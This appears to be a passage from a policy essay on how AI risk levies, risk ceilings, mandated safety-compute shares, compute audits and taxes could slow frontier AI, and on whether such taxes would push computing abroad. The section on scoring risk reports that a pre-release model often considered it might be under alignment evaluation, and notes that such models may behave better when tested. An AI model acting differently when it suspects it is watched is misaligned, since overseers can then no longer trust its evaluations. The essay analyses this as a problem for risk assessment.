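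This would supply only one of the two estimates a levy needs, because insurers estimate the damage from an event but not its likelihood. A $240 billion disaster implies a charge of $240 million a year if it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and $24 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000. Carpenter and colleagues don't propose charging labs. Terrorism insurance also charges the possible victims, so a higher premium on an office tower doesn't deter terrorists.

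Trout (2024) proposes requiring developers that train models above a compute threshold to join a federal program and pay fees based on their risk. The government would cover disaster losses, though no government could pay for an existential catastrophe. Trout prefers this to government backing for private insurers because it would let officials shape developers' incentives directly.

Private insurers might not be able to price AI risk yet. OpenAI could not buy as much cover for emerging AI risks as its possible lawsuits might require, according to EconoFact, which cites a 2025 Financial Times report. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed ways to verify clients' security well enough to make them safer. Investors might supply a price through catastrophe bonds, which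 AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes. These bonds pay high interest, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors who demanded 4 percentage points of extra interest would probably put the yearly chance of losing their money at less than 4 percent. But investors have little reason to price a disaster that would also wipe out the rest of their wealth.

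The law professor Gabriel Weil would use the courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that a developer responsible for a smaller accident should also pay punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe it risked. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. It also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident, with the same cause, that does $100 million of damage. To make the developer expect to pay for the larger risk, the court would have to award

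$1 billion / 0.01 = $100 billion

on top of the $100 million. Before releasing the model, the developer would then face an expected cost of about $1 billion, much as it would under an upfront levy. A court would also know more than a regulator setting rates in advance, because it could examine what had gone wrong.

The difficulties are serious. The award is 1,000 times the actual damage, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the damage would be constitutional. Many developers couldn't pay it. And if the catastrophe came without a smaller accident first, nobody would pay. Weil also favors compulsory liability insurance. He argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that letting developers choose their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest, whereas an insurer has its own money at stake when it judges the risk.

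### A ceiling on monthly risk

A government could also limit risk directly instead of taxing it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, suggests that the government could require each company to keep the existential risk it creates below, for example, 1 percent a month. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate a company's risk over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. In the paper's example, which has three companies at the frontier, a 1 percent limit cuts the total risk of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent. This limit is very loose compared with aviation, where regulators allow a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

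Under such a ceiling, a lab gains by withdrawing a model that misbehaves, or by using a safer method even if it needs ten times the compute. A risk levy would reward the same choices. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that companies will press assessors for low estimates and that a government could use subjective scores to punish a company it dislikes. A levy would have both problems, although a maximum rate would limit the punishment.

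In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government can promise both a ceiling on risk and a limit on delay. The danger in a given month is

danger = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

- h is the danger of running the current model.
- k × speed is the danger of advancing to a stronger one.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to it halves the danger.

Gan's example uses a risk ceiling of 4.92 percent a month for three labs together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety knowledge, S, has to reach ln(57), or about 4.05. If the labs put all their compute into safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month and takes at least 17.2 months to reach that level. The labs have 30 months, counting 18 for development at full speed and 12 of delay before a rival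 country might catch up.

How comfortable that is depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan infers the productivity from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation would cut the risk to 40 percent. If the true productivity is less than 57 percent of Gan's estimate, no plan can fulfill both promises.

In one plan, the labs spend a year entirely on safety research and then develop AI at the normal pace. Their compute quadruples during that year, so they can then match full-speed development with an eighth of their compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The plan works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. At that level, it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

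A ceiling fixes the level of danger, so the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. Gan finds that labs that slow down only when they reach the ceiling need 12 months of delay at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. Under a levy, labs could pay instead of waiting, and they probably would if safety research proved disappointing. In the earlier example, a $1 trillion lab gained $27.5 billion by finishing a month before its rivals. To hold such a lab at the ceiling, a levy would have to cost at least that much for each month saved.

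### Two labs under one levy

Suppose a government charges each lab a percentage of its spending on research compute, and sets that percentage by the assessed chance that the lab will cause a catastrophe in the coming year. The rates in this example are invented.

| Assessed yearly chance of catastrophe | Levy on research compute spending |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
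| From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 30% |
| Above 1 in 100 | 100% |

Labs A and B each spend $10 billion a year on research compute. The official assessor puts A's risk at 1 in 5,000 and B's at 1 in 500, so A owes $1 billion and B owes $3 billion. A 20 percent compute tax would also raise $4 billion in total, but B couldn't reduce its bill by becoming safer. The next table shows what happens if the assessor's estimates are ten times lower or higher.

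| Estimates used | Lab A owes | Lab B owes | B's saving if it became as safe as A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times lower | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Official | $1 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Ten times higher | $3 billion | $10 billion | $7 billion |

The highest estimates are a hundred times the lowest, and a tax equal to the expected harm would vary just as much, but under the levy A's bill varies only 15-fold and B's tenfold. B always owes more than A, so it has some reason to become safer. If better monitoring would bring B to A's level for $1.5 billion a year, the levy makes this worthwhile under the official or higher estimates, but not under the lower ones.

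The levy is a much weaker incentive when safety measures delay development. If B were the $1 trillion lab above and also had to delay its next model by a month, even a saving of $7 billion would be too small. A levy like this could pay for monitoring, security and extra testing that runs alongside development, but it would not persuade a racing lab to wait.

Errors that affect labs differently also weaken the incentive. Suppose the assessor charges 10 percent to a lab as safe as A 80 percent of the time and to a lab as risky as B 20 percent of the time, and otherwise charges 30 percent. B would then save an average of $1.2 billion by becoming as safe as A, which is less than the $1.5 billion cost of doing so. Raising the 30 percent rate to 36 percent would restore the incentive, but it would also overcharge safe labs more when the assessor misjudges them.

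### Scoring a model that suspects a test

Random errors like these are manageable, but nobody yet knows how large the errors in an AI risk score would be. Even with records of hundreds of bank failures, the FDIC struggled to predict which banks would fail. Garnett and colleagues report how well its scores predicted which small banks would fail in the following three years, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The method in use before 2016 would have scored 0.35 for 2006, just before the financial crisis, and 0.90 for 2009, when many banks were already in trouble. The newer method would have scored 0.70 for 2006, but the FDIC built it with data from the same crisis.

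AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes unresolved problems in identifying, analyzing and reducing the risks, including some that reflect a lack of scientific agreement. Shoukry cites the economist Edward Prescott's argument that risk-based pricing works badly where regulators can't observe the risk. The levy could pay for better assessment. Faivre and Cen count funding oversight among the main reasons to tax AI.

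Spending more on tests may not help if a model can recognize them. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The finding doesn't show that this model did so, but it makes good results harder to trust. If more capable models are also better at recognizing tests, the levy would undercharge the labs with the most dangerous models.

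A rough score can still reward safer conduct if much of it depends on what the lab does. Inspectors can check how well a lab protects its models from theft, how much of its AI agents' work it monitors and whether outside evaluators have full access, without relying on how a model behaves in a test. The FDIC included capital ratios in its first risk-based premiums partly because a weak bank could raise its ratio and immediately pay less. But firms can game a number that is easy to change, as the large banks did by cutting their derivatives at year-end. A lab might likewise buy whatever monitoring software earned points and ignore its alerts.

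An AI levy could also make developers pay for uncertainty about risk, by charging them the top rate for every new frontier model until they make a convincing safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. There is a precedent in banking. From 2007, the FDIC charged new banks in its safest category the highest rate in that category, because new banks fail more often. Under the invented schedule, Lab A would owe $10 billion a year until it made its safety case and $1 billion a year afterward, so it could afford to spend a great deal on tests that its models can't recognize.

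## Requirements to spend a set share on safety

A safety-spending mandate would set a legal minimum for what a lab spends on safety, whereas a risk levy gives the lab a reason to spend but lets it decide how much. No government appears to have passed such a mandate, so the evidence consists of proposals, a few figures from labs and two economic models. Whether a mandate slows frontier development depends on what a lab gives up to comply.

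### Where the compute would come from

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and splits them as Gan assumes, with 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. A new law then requires the lab to use at least 25 percent for safety. The table shows three ways to comply and how long each would delay a lab whose compute quadruples every year.

| Source of the extra safety compute | Capability | Safety | Customers | Total | Delay |
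| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the law | 50 | 5 | 45 | 100 | – |
| Capability research | 30 | 25 | 45 | 100 | 4.4 months |
| Customers | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 | None |
| New chips | 50 | 31.7 | 45 | 126.7 | None |

Only the first way slows the lab directly. In the second, customers lose almost half their compute and research continues as before. In the third, the lab buys about 27 more units, because each new chip also raises the amount that must go to safety. A lab whose compute grows fourfold a year adds that much in two months. For a lab that spends $40 billion a year on compute, the extra chips would cost almost $11 billion a year, so if it were short of money it would have to cut something. If every lab tried to buy more at once, chip prices would rise too.

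Anthropic might well cut customers' share of compute first. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the company's registration statement describes it as "first and foremost a research lab" and reports that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity. Gan infers that Anthropic limits sales to keep chips for research. A lab with these priorities would protect its research until it lost too much revenue.

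### The proposed shares and what labs spend now

The best-known proposal comes from *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. They called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Labs seem to be far below that. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research and development compute for safety work from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That figure covers a single week and relies on what Gan calls best-effort labels, and other labs don't appear to publish a comparable one. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers, so research took about 60 percent of the total. If research takes the same share of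 the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic now spends on compute, 6 percent of research spending is about $1.4 billion and a third would be $8 billion.

Compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Bengio and colleagues proposed a set share of budgets for safety. Budgets also pay for salaries, so a lab's safety share could be higher in money than in chip-hours.

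Suppose a lab with a fixed research budget has to raise safety's share of its research compute from 6 percent to a third. Capability research then falls from 94 to 67 percent, which delays the lab by about three months if its compute quadruples every year. A 41 percent tax on capability research would have the same effect. The lab avoids the delay if it takes the extra safety compute from serving customers instead.

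The AI Futures Project's proposal would largely prevent that. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a lab should use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The lab in the table would have to cut its capability research by nine tenths, which by Gan's formula lengthens an 18-month takeoff period by about 15 months. Buying more chips would hardly help, because the lab would need 1,000 units in total to get back to 50 for capability research. The customer minimum therefore accounts for much of the slowdown. The government would measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust both minimums if progress was too fast or too slow.

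In July 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. This was a fixed amount, not a share of its future compute. If a lab's compute quadruples every year, a fixed amount that starts at 20 percent of the total falls to 5 percent after one year and 1.25 percent after two. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work in May 2024.

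### How racing labs would respond

Gan also uses his model of three racing labs to test a law that sets the safety share but leaves each lab free to divide the rest. The results below are his, except for the second column, which applies his formulas to labs that keep capability research at 50 percent.

| Required safety share | Risk of catastrophe if research stays at 50% | Research share labs choose | Resulting risk | Risk if labs also follow a common pace |
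| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 65% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 46% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent would cut the risk by 29 percentage points if labs kept their old speed. But they speed up, which cancels about a quarter of that reduction. With more safety research, a delay reduces the risk by less, while the commercial prize stays the same, so labs have less reason to wait.

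In the model, labs that must spend 25 percent of their compute on safety put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers, because they earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. Real labs need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less.

The benefit of the mandate is also uncertain. Gan assumes that half of safety learning at the baseline share needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Under these assumptions, raising the share fivefold makes learning only 62 percent faster. Nobody has measured this relationship for real safety research.

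The last column shows how much further a limit on speed could reduce the risk. With a 25 percent safety share and the pace best for the labs as a group, the risk is 4.1 percent instead of 53.6 percent.

### Whether customers or research should pay

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan removes the race and lets a regulator set all three shares for a single lab. The regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

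Within these limits, the simplest rule keeps capability research at 50 percent of compute and moves some of the customers' share to safety. Safety rises to 14.8 percent, customers keep 35.2 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent. In Gan's racing model, even a 25 percent safety share left the risk at 54 percent. A smaller share does nearly as well here because the regulator stops the lab from speeding up.

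Doing the safety work early lowers the risk to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. The lab starts by spending more than a third of its compute on safety and returns to 5 percent by the midpoint of the capability range. What the lab learns early protects it at every later stage, and customers give up compute when the lab has fewer chips and less useful models. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, this schedule cuts it to 14 percent.

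Taking the compute from capability research reduces the danger about 25 percent more per unit, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn. But each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the takeoff period by about 0.11 months. After that, the lab no longer needs chips for capability research and can use them to serve customers. The more of those chips customers can use, the more they lose from a delay.

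Gan's threshold is 63.5 percent of the lab's compute. If customers will use more than this after the takeoff period, the extra safety compute should come from their share. If they will use less, some should come from capability research too. When customers can use all the freed chips, their share rises to 95 percent, so all the extra safety compute should come from them. When they can use none, their share stays at 45 percent, and the best constant rule cuts research to about 41 percent, which lowers the risk to 55 percent instead of 58.

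The threshold depends on how quickly extra compute loses value for customers. Gan assumes that their benefit grows with the square root of the compute they receive. If the benefit levels off faster, with the fourth root, the threshold rises to 240 percent, so research should contribute whatever customers can use. If it levels off more slowly, with an exponent of three quarters, the threshold falls to 43 percent and customers should contribute in both cases.

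The best source of compute for extra safety work also depends on how a lab already divides its compute. If more than 64 percent goes to capability research, a small cut to research causes so little delay that research should contribute in every case. Gan calculates from Anthropic's registration statement that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and on that basis he recommends taking the extra safety compute from research. But the other 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

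The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on several more assumptions. As in his other papers, Gan bases the starting risk and the productivity of safety research on the AI Futures Project's guesses. He also assumes that the regulator can see and control how the lab uses its compute, that rivals don't react, and that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If running the most advanced model remained dangerous afterward, with the danger falling only as safety knowledge grew, a similar constant rule would leave a 99 percent risk of catastrophe.

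### Tax credits and public money

A government could pay for safety work instead of requiring it. The law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel propose this in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, summarized in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. They would redirect existing research and development tax credits toward AI safety and give customers credits for buying safe AI. Companies that didn't comply with the rules would pay tax penalties that rose over time, and the money would fund public safety research.

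A credit doesn't take any compute away from capability research. A lab that already spends $1.4 billion a year on safety would get $280 million from a 20 percent credit for work it would have done anyway, and it could spend that money on a larger model. A credit only for spending above last year's level would avoid most of this waste. The penalties could slow a lab only if they were large compared with the value of finishing early. A credit seems more useful for improving safety research than for slowing frontier AI.

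In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates what society as a whole should spend, starting from what people pay to reduce their own risk of dying. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head. The right amount to spend is lower, because money may not remove much of the risk. Jones still finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified under most of the assumptions he tries, even without counting the welfare of future generations.

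For the US, 1 percent of GDP is more than $300 billion a year, about six times what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. No safety share could raise this much from a few labs. Jones's result therefore supports public funding better than it supports a required share, and Gan notes that Jones asks on the paper's last page whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. The estimate depends heavily on how effective the spending would be, which is as hard to measure for a government program as for a lab.

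### Telling safety work from capability work

A mandate gives labs a reason to call more of their work safety research. Suppose a lab uses 94 percent of its research compute for capabilities and 6 percent for safety. It could report 25 percent for safety by relabeling about a fifth of its capability research, without slowing down or becoming any safer.

Even an honest lab would have trouble deciding which spending counts as safety. Researchers developed methods of training models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make AI follow human wishes, but these methods also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Research on why a model makes mistakes can likewise help people control the model or improve it.

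This overlap also makes it harder to choose the right share. Gan tests fixed rules against 13 possible versions of how safety research works. When safety work doesn't advance capabilities, a rule chosen in advance comes within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest risk an informed regulator could reach with constant shares. When it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will be exact. They want one that experts can apply consistently and that still slows progress when companies redescribe their work to fit it. They would rather count a harmless project as capability research than miss one that speeds up AI. The simplest such definition would count everything a lab does as capability research, but then labs would have no room to do safety research or serve customers.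 A strict definition may also lead labs to do less of the safety work that makes their models better, because they would get no credit for it.

Lifland and colleagues would avoid much of this problem by requiring labs to publish their work. Auditors would check that a lab had published the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions, and wouldn't have to judge whether the work was really about safety. A lab that used this compute to improve its models would be giving the improvement to its rivals. In Gan's racing model, labs that published all their capability findings at once would have no head start to race for. But foreign labs could read the publications too, and some safety findings may be dangerous to release.

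I think publication is the most promising answer to relabeling, but it doesn't ensure that the research is useful. A lab could fill its quota with large, pointless experiments. This would still slow development if the lab took the chips from capability research, but the mandate would achieve nothing if the lab took them from serving customers, as labs would in Gan's racing model.

### Audited accounts of compute

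All of these rules require someone outside the lab to know how it uses its chips. Labs don't yet keep the necessary records. Gan quotes Anthropic's registration statement as saying that the company assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures such as its allocation of compute.

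In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that labs regularly publish accounts of their compute use, checked by independent auditors. In Larsen and Dean's scheme, a lab first records every job that runs on its chips, with its chip-hours, chip type and the model involved. It converts the hours to a common unit because newer chips do more work per hour. People and AI models then sort the jobs into capability research and other uses. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capability research. The lab also estimates how much of its compute was idle and publishes the share that went to each use.

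In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical example, a lab starts with about two thirds of its compute in capability research, 19 percent in serving customers and 4 percent in other research. To slow down, it cuts capability research to about a fifth of its compute and raises customer service to 51 percent and other research to 11 percent. Larsen and Dean think basic accounts would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to mislead, but more thorough auditing could make them reliable enough.

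Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction on AI research short of switching off the chips needs verified accounts of how labs use their compute. An auditor who sees only part of a lab's compute can't tell whether the lab is doing restricted work on the rest. The accounts would also let a lab that slowed down voluntarily prove it to its rivals.

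A tax on research compute needs the same records. Suppose a lab spends $40 billion a year on compute, $24 billion of it on research, and pays a 100 percent tax on the research part. If it reports $2 billion of research compute as compute used to serve customers, it saves $2 billion in tax. The tax authority therefore has to check the customer figures as carefully as the research figures.

How much detail auditors need depends on the instrument. For a tax on all of a lab's compute, they need only the total. For a tax on research compute, they must also separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers. If the law exempts safety research from the tax or sets a minimum share for it, they must also separate safety research from capability research, unless the law instead uses a test such as whether the research is published.

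## Whether a tax would move computing abroad

All of these rules depend on a lab's chips staying where the government can count them. A lab that owes a high tax at home might train its models in a country without one. Economists call this leakage, and measure it as the rise in an activity abroad divided by the fall at home. If a tax cuts American labs' use of compute at home by 100 units and raises use abroad by 30, the leakage rate is 30 percent and the world's total falls by 70 units.

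### Four ways out of a tax

A lab or its cloud provider can avoid an American tax on electricity or chip-hours by building its next data center in another country, but this is the slowest way to do it. Renting is faster, because the lab only has to sign a contract with a foreign data center and send its training job over the internet.

Neither move avoids the tax if the law taxes an American lab on the compute it uses anywhere in the world. The lab would have to move its legal home by putting itself under a foreign parent company, though its staff and chips could stay in California. The fourth kind of leakage can happen without a lab moving. Foreign labs that owe no tax win customers and researchers from the taxed labs, buy the chips those labs no longer want, and train more models.

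The table shows who would still owe each tax.

| Tax on | Lab that builds abroad | Lab that rents abroad | Lab that moves its legal home | Foreign rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity or chip-hours used in the US | No | No | Yes | Only for computing in the US |
| American companies' research compute worldwide | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chips, when the maker sells them | Yes | Yes, through the rent | Yes | Only on chips from taxed makers |
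| AI services sold in the US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only on US sales |

All the data center taxes that American legislators proposed in 2026 belong in the first row. A tariff on chips does too, because it applies only to chips that enter the country.

### What decides where data centers go

The best evidence on how taxes affect location comes from American states, which have competed for data centers with tax breaks for years. Georgia exempts servers and some construction materials from sales tax. DOAA's *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), a summary by the state's auditors, reports that University of Georgia researchers attributed 30 percent of the state's data centers to the exemption and concluded that companies would have built the other 70 percent anyway. The exemption cost Georgia $474 million in fiscal year 2025.

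The effect can fade as other states copy the tax break. *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd 2025) estimates that Minnesota's exemption accounted for 50 percent of data center construction there in 2013 but only 24 percent in 2024. An earlier study for Virginia's legislature estimated 90 percent for that state, but noted that its data were too thin for an accurate estimate. Justice and Shepherd's lower estimates are more believable because they had a national database of active, planned and unfinished data centers.

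Even the lower numbers imply a strong response. If computing equipment makes up 78 percent of a data center's cost, as CCIA estimates, Minnesota's 6.875 percent sales tax adds about 5 percent to the total. That 5 percent difference therefore determined the location of between a quarter and a half of construction, an elasticity of roughly 5 to 13. The delay calculations used elasticities of only 0.5 to 2 for how much compute a lab buys in total. Companies are much more willing to move their computing than to change how much they do, at least when the alternative is a similar site in the next state.

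Other countries are less alike, and companies consider tax late when choosing a site. Justice and Shepherd describe companies first ruling out places prone to floods or earthquakes, then looking at roads, fiber and above all the price and availability of electricity, and considering tax breaks only once they have a short list. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a review by the state legislature's audit commission, attributes northern Virginia's dominance to its fiber network, cheap and reliable power, available land and nearby customers, as well as the state's tax exemption. Industry representatives all told JLARC that ending the exemption would hurt the state, but they had an interest in keeping it. Better evidence may come from Ohio, where the governor has suspended new exemptions, according to the National Taxpayers Union.

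Training is probably easier to move than other computing because it doesn't have to be near customers. JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, therefore thinks remote parts of the state could compete for it. Training might equally go to another country, such as Brazil.

Power shortages and difficulty getting permits could push labs abroad even without a tax. JLARC expected demand for electricity in Virginia to double within ten years if nothing held it back, and thought building enough power plants and lines would be very difficult. ITIF reports that AI companies have begun looking for foreign sites as American officials resist construction, and names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as destinations. In Abu Dhabi, developers are planning a 5-gigawatt campus whose first large tenant is OpenAI. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the finished campus could run the equivalent of 3.3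 million H100s, about twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The Malaysian state of Johor has grown into a major data center hub, partly by serving Chinese companies.

For now, there is little foreign computing capacity to rent. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the US 77 percent of total compute capacity and China 12 percent. If these are shares of the world total, all other countries together have 11 percent, which is about what OpenAI alone uses. A large lab could not move most of its training to rented foreign machines until new data centers were built, which would take years. Those data centers would also need chips, and the US government decides how many of the best ones go to the Gulf and much of Asia.

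### Carbon prices and leakage

Climate policy has driven fewer factories abroad than economists expected. A 2014 review by Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion covered 25 studies that mostly used economic models to predict leakage from carbon prices. The predicted rates ranged from 5 to 25 percent and averaged 14 percent.

Studies of what happened in Europe after its carbon market began found even less leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for changes in trade and found no evidence of leakage. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, found no sign that multinationals had shifted emissions from their European sites to those elsewhere, which should be the easiest way to leak.

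These findings are less reassuring about a compute tax than they seem. Carbon prices were low for most of the period the studies cover, and the EU gave free permits to the industries most likely to leave. Steel and cement are also heavy, so a company that moves its plant abroad has to pay to ship the product back, whereas it can send a trained model over an undersea cable for almost nothing.

### The tax rate at which a lab would move

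Suppose a lab is planning a site that will supply a quarter of its research compute. A domestic site would cost $10 billion a year before tax for five years, or $50 billion in total. An untaxed site abroad would cost 15 percent more, because of poorer infrastructure and the expense of guarding the lab's models there, and would open six months later.

The higher running cost adds $7.5 billion. The cost of the delay depends on how much research the lab loses. If the pace of research is proportional to the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a lab with three quarters of its planned compute works at 87 percent of its planned pace and loses about 0.8 months of progress over six months. In the earlier example, finishing a month sooner was worth $27.5 billion to a $1 trillion lab, so this loss costs about $22 billion.

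The lab moves when the tax on the home site is larger than both costs together:

t > ($7.5 billion + $22.1 billion) / $50 billion = 59%

| Foreign site | Extra running cost | Cost of delay | Tax rate at which the lab moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% dearer, opens 6 months later | $15 billion | $22.1 billion | 74% |
| 15% dearer, opens 6 months later | $7.5 billion | $22.1 billion | 59% |
| 15% dearer, opens 3 months later | $7.5 billion | $11.1 billion | 37% |
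| 15% dearer, opens on time | $7.5 billion | None | 15% |

The last row matters most after the first year or two. A lab that knows the tax is coming can order its foreign site six months earlier and lose no time, so only the higher running cost abroad keeps it at home. Existing data centers can't be moved, but they soon become a small part of the total. If a lab's compute quadruples every year, the data centers it has now will provide only a quarter of its compute a year from now.

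These numbers imply a limit on how long a tax confined to American soil can delay a lab. With a fixed budget and fourfold annual growth, a 15 percent tax delays a lab by a little over one month, and a 59 percent tax delays it by four months. A one-year delay would require a tax of 100 percent or much more, and at that rate the lab in this example would put every new site abroad. The 15 percent figure is invented, however. If no foreign country could offer enough power, chips or security at a reasonable price, a domestic tax could cause a much longer delay.

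Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation warn that neither Warner's nor Wyden's proposal covers data centers outside the US, so both might push construction abroad, and other AI investment might follow. The warning seems overstated, because these proposals would add 3 percent or less to costs. That could move the few projects for which the US and another country are almost equally attractive, but most labs have much larger reasons to stay or go.

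ITIF makes the stronger claim that a compute tax would not hinder AI development worldwide and would only direct investment elsewhere. That amounts to a leakage rate of 100 percent. Neither the state studies nor the carbon studies support a figure that high, and ITIF doesn't offer an estimate. But its prediction could be nearly right within a few years if the tax were steep enough to slow the frontier and applied only to computing in the US. Faivre and Cen also expect mobile firms to move their training unless countries act together. They suggest taxing consumption partly because customers are harder to relocate than data centers.

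### Taxing chips when their makers sell them

Mowshowitz's tax on chip sales would apply wherever a chip ends up running, because the government would collect it before the chip got there. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why chips suit such a policy better than data or algorithms, which people can copy freely. Officials can detect large clusters of chips, count them and keep them from particular buyers, and only a few companies can design or make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print their finest patterns.

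The levy would have to be about $88,000 per chip to match a tax of $2 per chip-hour on a chip that runs nonstop for five years, or about 43,800 hours. That is nearly three times the $30,000 price of an H100. The government could refund part of the levy for chips that serve customers. Google designs its own AI chips and uses many of them itself, so the law would also have to cover chips that a company makes for its own use.

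The US could not tax chips as they leave the country, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. That may be why the government collects its 25 percent of H200 sales to China as an import tariff. Most AI chips sold to buyers outside the US never pass through it. Congress might be able to tax American designers on their worldwide chip sales, but the courts would probably have to settle how far the ban on export taxes reaches. Taiwan could collect the levy at the factory with less legal trouble, but it would have little reason to do so without American pressure or a share of the money.

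Sastry and colleagues write that governing AI through compute risks smuggling, evasion and "decoupling", in which buyers turn to suppliers outside the system. A high levy would help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei in every country that could buy from them.

### Taxing a company's computing worldwide

The US already taxes some of the foreign profits of its companies, and it could tax their research compute the same way. An American lab would add up its chip-hours in Virginia, Abu Dhabi and Johor and pay one rate on the total. In the worked example, the lab would then owe the same tax at either site, and the foreign site would still cost more, so the lab would stay.

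The Internal Revenue Service could enforce this through the American parent company, which has to hand over its subsidiaries' records and its contracts with foreign data centers. Checking those records is harder abroad, where a host government might refuse to let American auditors in. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips and mandatory reports from cloud providers on large training jobs, both of which would help.

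Companies could move their legal home abroad, but current law makes this difficult. If the old shareholders keep at least 80 percent of the new foreign parent, the US still treats the group as American for tax purposes. To get below 80 percent, Anthropic or OpenAI would have to merge with a foreign company more than a quarter of its own size. The rule doesn't stop researchers from leaving to start a new lab in London or Dubai, and a very high tax would make investors more willing to back them.

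### Charging for AI services at the border

A charge on AI services sold in the US would also apply to foreign labs. The EU has a similar charge for carbon. Since January 2026, companies that import steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen or electricity into the EU have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in producing them. The rate follows the EU's own carbon price, and importers can subtract any carbon price already paid abroad.

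Suppose the US taxes research compute at 100 percent. A foreign lab spends $6 billion a year on research compute, earns a third of its revenue from American customers, and pays a 20 percent compute tax at home. The US would assign a third of the research compute, or $2 billion, to American sales. It would tax that share at $2 billion, minus the $400 million the lab paid on it at home, leaving $1.6 billion. With its $1.2 billion of home tax, the lab would pay $2.8 billion on $6 billion of compute, a rate of about 47 percent, while its American rivals would pay 100 percent.

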